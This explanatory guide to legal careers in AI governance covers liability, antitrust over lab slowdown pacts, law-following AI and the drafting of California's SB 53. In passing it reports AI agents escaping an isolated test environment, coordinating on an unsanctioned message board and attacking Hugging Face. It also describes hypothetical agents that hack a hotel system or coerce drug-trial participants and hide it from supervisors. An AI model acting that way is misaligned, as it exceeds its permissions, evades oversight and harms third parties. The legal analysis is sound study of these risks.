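# Legal careers in AI governance: liability, administrative law and legislative drafting

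## What lawyers do in AI governance

AI governance is the work of setting and enforcing rules for the developers and users of artificial intelligence. Lawyers draft the rules, advise the companies and agencies subject to them, argue over their meaning in court and look for weaknesses in them. Much of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the leading ones are American, so American law matters most, though European law also applies to developers that offer their models in the European Union.

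Five kinds of legal instrument bind such a company. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds every company it covers. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a power granted by statute. It usually carries the detail, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded that power. (The EU's AI Act is titled a "Regulation", but the EU's legislature passed it and it works as a statute.) A court decision binds the parties, and a higher court's ruling also binds the courts below it, so one injured customer's lawsuit can settle the rule for a whole industry. A contract binds only those who sign it, but they can promise things that no legislature has required. A treaty binds states, and usually affects a developer only once a state has put its terms into domestic law.

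The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank on the law of advanced AI, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours both believe too few lawyers work on these instruments.

In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) see a particular role for lawyers because they view getting an AI system to do what people want as another case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. Company law and trust law have dealt with that problem for centuries. Lawyers also have practice writing rules for situations that nobody can list in advance.

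### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI was originally called the Legal Priorities Project. Its August 2020 launch announcement traces the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018 (effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). LawAI dates its origins to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project at Harvard with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund.

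The founders of the Legal Priorities Project wanted to find out which legal research would do the most good. Its 2021 research agenda covered AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions and research about research, with space governance and animal law as possible additions. In 2022 the project had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers and spent about $1.1 million. By LawAI's own account, the project then dropped everything but AI because it judged that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that rigorous legal research on it was missing. The staff had grown to 28 by the end of 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

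LawAI now has three teams. The US Law and Policy team studies what powers agencies already have over AI, how rules might use computing power to regulate developers, and how liability and insurance law will apply to AI if left unchanged. It also drafts model legislation and briefs legislative staff. The EU Law team focuses on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and is writing a legal commentary on them with the University of Cambridge. Winter, LawAI's director, advised the European AI Office on its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The third team, Legal Frontiers, works on ideas that no legislature has yet taken up. O'Keefe leads it. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019 and worked at OpenAI before taking that role, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* page.

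### Company and charity law

One of O'Keefe's earliest ideas relied on contract alone. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a promise to give away part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity, well before any of them is rich enough for the promise to be costly. The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

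In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. Its total for the year is roughly $488 billion.

American directors must act in the best interests of the company, so a shareholder might object if they promised to give away a large share of any extraordinary future profits from AI. "The Windfall Clause", a paper by Cullen O'Keefe, Carrick Flynn and colleagues, argues that directors could lawfully make this promise under the business judgment rule. Courts applying the rule defer to managers' decisions even where the expected benefit is intangible or uncertain, and they judge a decision by how it looked when it was made. The promise would look cheap at signing.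 For a company with a 1 percent chance in 2019 of reaching such profits by 2060, the paper put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. Stock options are lawful for the same reason. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year in which investors had valued the company at only $100 million, and he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd as pay for 2005, but the grant was lawful because the options had a modest value at the time.

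The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the chance of success being only 1 percent. At 20 percent, the same arithmetic gives an expected cost of about $13 billion, which a court might be less willing to accept. A company that waits until success is likely therefore can't rely comfortably on this defence.

Critics have asked why governments should not simply tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a willing company can adopt a clause without the political majority a tax would need, and the proceeds can cross borders. They are less confident that a clause would prevent evasion. Careful drafting can close accounting loopholes and provide for monitoring, but it can do little about a company rich enough to ignore its promises.

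Charity law gives public officials a power that contract law does not. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can go to court to keep a charity's assets devoted to the charity's purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, so when it set out to restructure its commercial arm, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both let the plan proceed on conditions, which they could impose without a statute about AI. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the authority to halt the release of a model.

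### When rival labs agree to slow down

In 2024, Arbel and colleagues listed as an open question whether an agreement to pause AI development, or otherwise to coordinate on safety, would break antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination took place in public on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement.

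The labs' own statements may cause them legal trouble. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, so a lawyer first looks for an agreement. A company that slows down by itself has made none, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, such as a pact among rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

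Safety is a difficult defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason concerns the effect on competition, and a defendant may not argue that competition itself is the danger. Labs that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is unsafe would sound much like the engineers. A shared method for testing models is much easier to defend because it helps customers compare products. The plaintiffs' evidence also includes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs called on the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. The labs' lawyers can respond that American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly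 ask the government to act.

People disagree about whether Congress or the agencies should go further. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate that asked contributors whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel or whether such cooperation needs special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. According to Huamani, Amodei's essay acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and wrote that the government would not need to take part itself.

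On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it may legally do on its own. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The plaintiffs say rivals may not make that kind of promise to each other. Lawyers asked to reduce the legal risk would probably remove anything about prices and release dates, and would prefer that a regulator impose the limit so that the companies are following a rule rather than an agreement among themselves.

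### Treaties

Agreements between states also raise the questions of where to put the rules and what the rules should target. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has written a book on the architecture of global AI governance, addressed the first question in 2020 with Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp. They argued that a single world body for AI would carry more political weight than many separate forums and would spare poorer states the cost of attending all of them. But large treaty bodies are slow to change, and a badly designed one could be worse than separate forums.

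*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Maas and some thirty other scholars wrote together, considers whether legal duties should apply to a system's design or its use. The laws of war mostly govern how states use a weapon rather than its design. The International Court of Justice held that the legality of even nuclear weapons depends mainly on the circumstances of their use. Exceptions include biological weapons, which by their nature cannot spare civilians. The proceedings suggest that AI may be another exception in some settings. If a state cannot see why a system acts as it does, and supervises it only loosely, then rules about use come too late and the duty has to apply to the design.

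A treaty lawyer who accepted this would have to turn it into clauses. States already have a duty to review the legality of a new weapon before they deploy it, so one clause might extend that review to AI systems and say what evidence counts. Another would have to define the systems covered in terms that still apply after a few years of technical change. The inspection clauses would be harder to write, because a state must let foreign inspectors see enough of its data centres to be believed without revealing its secrets. Some existing law is also very hard to turn into a design requirement. For example, whether an attack is proportionate depends on its "military advantage", which nobody has managed to reduce to a calculation.

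### Law-following AI

The research behind that workshop, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. An agent loyal to its principal could be an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever the principal is likely to gain and unlikely to get caught, or a law-following AI, which refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means to lawful ends. The article proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and require developers to build agents that meet those duties.

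The case is strongest for government. Lawsuits do little to deter officials, because immunity doctrines shield them and the state often pays their damages. Conscience or fear of prison holds many officials back, but an AI agent that simply does what its principal wants has neither.

John Nay's "law informs code" sounds similar to O'Keefe's law-following AI but has a different purpose. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) starts from the problem that no developer can write down the value of every action in every situation an AI might meet. Contract drafters face the same problem and handle it with broad standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, which courts then apply to facts that nobody foresaw. Nay proposes that AI learn these methods from legal texts so that it can interpret vague instructions, and learn from public law what a society values. Nay expressly leaves aside whether the AI's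 own behaviour is legal, which is O'Keefe's central question. Nay's article quotes a definition from O'Keefe's first post on the subject, *Law-Following AI 1*, also published in 2022.

Suppose a benefits agency pays claimants through an AI agent, and an official orders the AI to stop paying one group because of a new and disputed reading of the statute that no court has ruled on. A henchman AI would estimate the chance of a lawsuit. An agent of the kind Nay proposes would understand the order and its background well, but the proposal doesn't require it to refuse.

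A law-following agent has to decide whether an order is legal, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways of doing so. It could rely on its own reading of the statute, which is risky because an eccentric reading would take effect in every case the agent handles. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decision to a human authority. Federal judges already do this when they apply state law that the state's courts have left unsettled. In making the prediction, the agent may not count on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, which leaves the agent with little to predict.

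Suppose the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that a court would find the order unlawful. The article sets no threshold for refusing. It says only that agents should probably be able to take some actions they expect to be illegal, since people aren't held to perfect obedience either. The agent might consult a human lawyer. The official might reply that the president's interpretation of the law binds the whole executive branch, which the article also lists as an open question. The proposal gives a clear answer when an order is plainly criminal, but leaves cases like this one to further research. LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*, planned for about a hundred people in June, had several of the same questions on its programme.

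O'Keefe and colleagues think the most serious objection may be that government could adopt AI too slowly to do its work if an agency must show that an agent follows the law before using it. They are optimistic that requirements can be designed to avoid this, but admit that this work remains to be done. Their reply is thin, but the rest of their article supplies a better one. The requirement could cover only core laws, such as the constitution and the criminal law, and only posts where an unlawful act would do great harm. An agency could then automate its routine work without delay.

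Other critics worry about what making AI obey the law would achieve. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that talk of an AI's duties may draw attention away from its developer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an act may be harmless when a person does it and harmful when AI does it at enormous speed or scale. Obeying present law would not prevent that harm, so legislators would have to change the law.

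### In-house counsel

Lawyers inside organisations spend much of their time on routine legal work. The *General Counsel* posting from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit with staff in Britain and the United States, listed dozens of visas a year, charity filings, lobbying rules in three jurisdictions and occasional questions about export controls. The salary range was $150,000 to $210,000, and candidates had to be qualified to practise law in one of the two countries.

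The same kind of post at a frontier developer involves more direct work on the rules themselves. Ben Rossen litigated at several law firms and later worked as a senior attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, and for the House of Representatives' Energy and Commerce Committee, before joining OpenAI. BBB National Programs' *Ben Rossen*, a 2025 speaker's biography, describes him as head of OpenAI's policy legal team, where he analyses AI bills around the world, guides the company's strategy on frontier model regulation and advises on how it governs its own releases. A lawyer in that job can see how a draft bill would affect an unannounced model. But the lawyer owes duties of loyalty and confidentiality to the company, so most of what they learn will stay there.

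## Liability: making developers pay for the risks they create

A frontier developer's in-house lawyers also have to work out what the company would owe if one of its models harmed somebody who had never agreed to use it. This falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money.

In July 2026 the injured party was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

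### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

A simpler, invented case shows how the rules differ. A travel agency tells an AI agent to find cheap hotel rooms. The agent breaks into the booking system of a small hotel chain, which has never dealt with the agency or the agent's developer, and corrupts its records. The chain loses $5 million and sues the developer.

Under negligence, the usual rule, the chain must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. In practice, its lawyers must name something the developer should have done, such as running a test or blocking certain commands, and show that it would have prevented the break-in. If the developer did everything a careful company would have done, it owes nothing.

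Under strict liability, the chain has to prove only that the agent caused the loss, no matter how careful the developer was. American courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger.

Under either rule, the chain would get $5 million, which lawyers call compensatory damages. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they normally require malice or recklessness. The chain might win them if it found emails showing that managers had watched the agent break into other systems during testing and released it anyway.

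American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss when the claimant had no contract with the defendant, so the chain's lawyers would argue that corrupting the records damaged the chain's property. They would also have to decide whether to sue the travel agency. In many states a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them.

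### Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the current American tort system cannot deal with catastrophic AI risk, because most of the expected harm would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants to combine strict liability with a new kind of punitive damages.

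Weil starts from the point that developers impose risks on people outside the company. On the podcast AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he imagined a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company would take this bet even though everyone else would want it to refuse.

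Economists usually recommend taxing harms of this kind. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he thinks a tax is a poor fit for AI. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because every tonne does the same damage, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. With AI, an injured person can often identify the system responsible, but nobody can measure beforehand how much risk a given model adds. A tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers alike.

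Developers also create benefits that they can't charge for, so making them pay for every harm might discourage useful work. Weil argues that governments should subsidise those benefits directly, as Congress already does with billions of dollars. This is right in principle, but Congress could easily pass the liability law and leave the subsidies too small.

Weil next argues that negligence is too hard to prove. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the hotel chain may be unable to name a precaution that would have worked. Courts are also unlikely to accept "don't release it" as a precaution. This part of the argument gets weaker as standards develop. If the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, published guidelines on testing agents, ignoring them would be evidence of negligence, and breaking a binding rule could automatically establish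 it. But negligence law only requires developers to follow established practice, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented.

Strict liability doesn't help when the harm is too large for anyone to pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A model that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, and most of the families would get nothing. As Weil points out in Noema, a company facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

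Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for these uninsurable risks after smaller accidents, while the developer can still pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million altogether. The court finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. It would divide that $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

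### The damages formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible catastrophe by its probability and summing the results. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages. CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how closely the uninsurable risk is tied to this claimant's kind of injury, and EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

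Suppose that releasing the hotel-booking agent carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. Suppose also that the break-in, which costs $5 million, had a 1 percent chance of happening. CP is then $5 million and CT is 1 percent of that, or $50,000, so the claimant's damages are 100 times the expected compensable harm. If the break-in is the only accident that can happen, EP and EA are equal, and S is $10 million × 100, or $1 billion. A developer with a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion faces an expected cost of $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

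The result depends on CT being the harm expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but he also writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT would be $5 million, the award would be $10 million, and the developer's expected cost would be only $100,000. The drug trial example has the same problem. An award of $2 billion covers the full risk only if the accident was certain. If the chance of an accident was 10 percent, the award should have been $20 billion.

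The last fraction contains Weil's condition that precautions against the small accident must also reduce the large risk. If measures that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. A filter that kept the agent away from hotel websites would have prevented the break-in, but the agent could still attack a power grid. Without the condition, developers would have good reason to buy many such filters.

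Now suppose the agent could also misprice rooms through bad arithmetic, an accident that is also 1 percent likely and costs $5 million. EP is 0.9 for the break-in and 0.1 for the arithmetic, so the average is 0.5. CT doubles to $100,000. The break-in now brings punitive damages of $900 million and the arithmetic $100 million. The expected total is still $10 million, but $9 million of it comes from the break-in, the accident that resembles a catastrophe.

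### Constitutional limits

The hotel chain's $1 billion and the drug trial's $2 billion are each 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down an award 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil accepts that courts dislike high multiples, but notes that some precedents support them. The most useful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is much less helpful, because the Court held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the case.

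Weil is right that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But neither can override the federal Constitution, so his formula would need a Supreme Court willing to follow *TXO*. Legal scholars could help by finding a form of payment that a court would not treat as punishment.

### Disagreement over the probabilities

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by large factors, and the award is proportional to the estimate used. If the chain's expert put the risk at one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the $1 billion would become $100 billion. Weil would ask the jury what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the system. The accident could help experts decide which dangers to examine, but they could not raise their probability estimates just because it happened.

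The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, under which damages rise with the number of items a case matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. This would give juries less discretion, but Weil finds the list arbitrary and thinks many of its items are matters of degree. He expects juries to make mistakes and thinks this is tolerable as long as their awards are right on average. But even then, developers would pay too little overall, because they pay low awards in full and excessive ones only until their money runs out.

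A developer that doesn't believe in the risk may ignore the threat of damages. Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover accordingly. The developer could release the model only if it had enough capital of its own or found an insurer willing to provide that cover at a price it could afford. Insurers lose money when they underestimate risks, so Weil expects them to be more cautious than developers.

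The insurance requirement would probably matter more than the damages, because it takes effect before anyone gets hurt. But if insurers won't cover more than $10 billion and the regulator decides that a model could do $1 trillion of damage, few developers could release it, and the requirement would become a ban. Release would then depend on the regulator's estimate, which Weil wanted to avoid relying on, though he does call the arrangement a hybrid of liability and regulation. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislative staff drafting such a law would have to address that.

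### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if small accidents rarely come before large ones. A model that behaves well until it can do enormous harm, for example, would never produce a case. When small accidents are possible but unlikely, the formula can partly correct for this by raising the award. If the developer halves the chance of the break-in without reducing the uninsurable risk, the award doubles to $2 billion and the expected cost stays at $10 million. But once the chance falls below 0.1 percent, the award exceeds $10 billion, which is more than the insurance covers.

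The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describe an alternative proposal that would make AI companies share responsibility for one another's catastrophes. Each company would then have a reason to share safety tools with its rivals and monitor their conduct. This incentive would not depend on a small accident happening first. But even together, the companies could not pay for a large enough disaster, and any agreements to reduce their shared risk might raise the antitrust questions they already face.

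### Liability or regulation

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They thought tort law handles very large harms badly, that courts develop it too slowly for AI, and that reckless companies may ignore it. They also worried that strict liability could hold back innovation.

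Weil replied that regulators have to estimate the same risks before any system has failed. They also have to know what companies should do about those risks, while liability leaves that decision to the developers, who have most of the expertise. He largely agrees that liability is slow, which is why he wants legislatures to act before the first cases. He also opposes following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear companies' liability and required them to insure up to the cap. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, and he wants developers to bear the largest risks so that they avoid them.

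His reply is a strong argument against detailed rules about how to build a model, but a weaker one against simple rules. A duty to test models for hacking ability before release is worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a thousand, whereas calculating Weil's damages requires an estimate of that chance. The two approaches can also coexist. Weil asks only that any statute creating new rules include a "savings clause", a provision stating that the rules do not displace tort claims. Legislative staff have to remember to include this clause, because injured people could lose their ability to sue without it.

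Weil gives a fairly long list of things tort law cannot do. A developer could move to a country with weaker liability, or a government could take over AI development itself. Few companies can keep out hackers working for a foreign government. No single person has a legal claim over election disinformation. If a company publishes its model and its rivals respond by speeding up and cutting corners, no court would hold that company liable for the rivals' accidents. Weil accepts that several of these problems may require regulation or treaties.

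### American law in late 2026

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, agrees. A federal framework from earlier in 2026 was friendlier to developers and opposed holding them responsible when a third party misuses their tools (summarised by The Fulcrum).

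Existing law may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires proof of intent, and the hotel chain would struggle to show that any person intended the break-in. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents decide whether the developer or the user pays. Litigators therefore have unusual influence now, since their first cases will set many of the rules. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair trade practices could already support civil claims, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

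Two proposals from that autumn would change the hotel chain's position. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The travel agency would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties. The developer's standard is close to negligence, so the chain's lawyers would still have to argue about which precautions were reasonable.

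Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, goes further. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is the strict liability that Weil wants. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the proposal as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue. Publishing a discussion draft before introducing a bill lets scholars and companies object to its wording. Staff then have to settle questions such as who counts as the developer after another company has modified a model.

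State legislators can start from a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which Tsalidis (2026) drafted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, remains liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Strict liability for catastrophes alone doesn't solve the bankruptcy problem Weil raises, so a legislator using the bill would need to check where the money for damages would come from.

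### The chatbot lawsuits

In the best-known injury suit so far, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes a consumer chatbot, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which American law protects strongly. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let her product liability claim proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. As of December 2025, no court had ruled on liability in any of the chatbot suits (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025).

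Lawyers bringing similar claims can now follow the same approach, focusing on flaws in the product's design, such as missing age checks, and saying as little as possible about particular sentences it produced. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would write product liability for AI into federal law. It would give claimants four grounds for suing, including negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. Staff working on the bill have to decide how far to depart from the state law that judges already know.

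### European product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The rules on disclosure and presumptions may be the most valuable provisions for litigators, because the developer holds nearly all the records.

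The hotel chain could not use the directive because only individuals can claim under it, and even they can't recover for property or data used only for business. The directive provides no punitive damages, and a developer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence weakens the incentive Weil wants, because it protects companies from liability for dangers that nobody yet understands.

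AI companies can still be liable under other areas of European law. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Each of the 27 EU countries also has to write the directive into its own law, which creates drafting work for government lawyers. The directive does not apply in Britain, which still relies on its Consumer Protection Act of 1987. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing that Act in 2025.

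## Drafting AI laws and the powers of agencies

Liability law mostly applies after harm has happened, but legislatures can also tell developers what to do beforehand. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

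### How SB 53 became law

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After an expert report emphasized transparency and reporting, Wiener amended SB 53 to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A legislator's staff do much of the legal work at this stage, deciding what the bill should achieve and negotiating with people who object to it.

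Outside groups often supply the idea for a bill and sometimes the first draft. California calls such a group the bill's sponsor. SB 53 had three: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless it was amended.

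A nonpartisan drafting office then puts the policy into statutory language. California has an Office of Legislative Counsel, and so does each house of Congress. Its lawyers work for members of both parties and take no position on whether a bill is wise. They check that it fits the existing code and uses terms consistently. Committee counsel, called consultants in California, analyse the bill for the members who will vote on it and suggest amendments. They often have to work quickly. The Assembly analysis, for example, warned that some groups' positions might be out of date because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

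Once the governor signs a bill, agency lawyers take over the work. Under California's SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. If the developer contests the suit, a judge interprets the statute.

### Which models SB 53 covers

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

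Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The first run is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. The fine-tuning counts because the law includes the phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning". Without it, the company's lawyers would argue that "trained" refers only to the first run.

The answer is less clear if a second company downloads the model and does the tuning. The law places duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The second company used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself, so its lawyers would argue that it falls outside the definition. The first company never passed the threshold either, so on that reading the frontier model has no frontier developer. The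 attorney general could reply that the original run counts towards the second company's total, and the text gives some support to both sides.

The words "intends to use" also affect when a company becomes a frontier developer. If the first company planned the tuning from the start, it became one when it began the first run, and an internal schedule could prove that plan.

The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines an affiliate by control, so a rich parent company can't avoid the test by training models through a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions from investors and almost no revenue would not count as large, however dangerous its model.

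### Lessons from SB 1047

The same model would probably have fallen outside the final version of SB 1047, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Its separate test for tuning applied only to models that were already covered and required at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The example meets neither condition. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulators would presume that the model posed systemic risk before any tuning, because the Act's threshold is 10^25 operations.

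SB 1047 also shows how a single conjunction can change which models a law covers. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance test would have covered efficient models that used less computing power. After companies objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed that test and added the $100 million cost test, joined to the computing threshold by *and*. At 2024 prices the cost test excluded no models, since any model above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million to train. But as computing got cheaper, the law would have excluded a growing number of large models.

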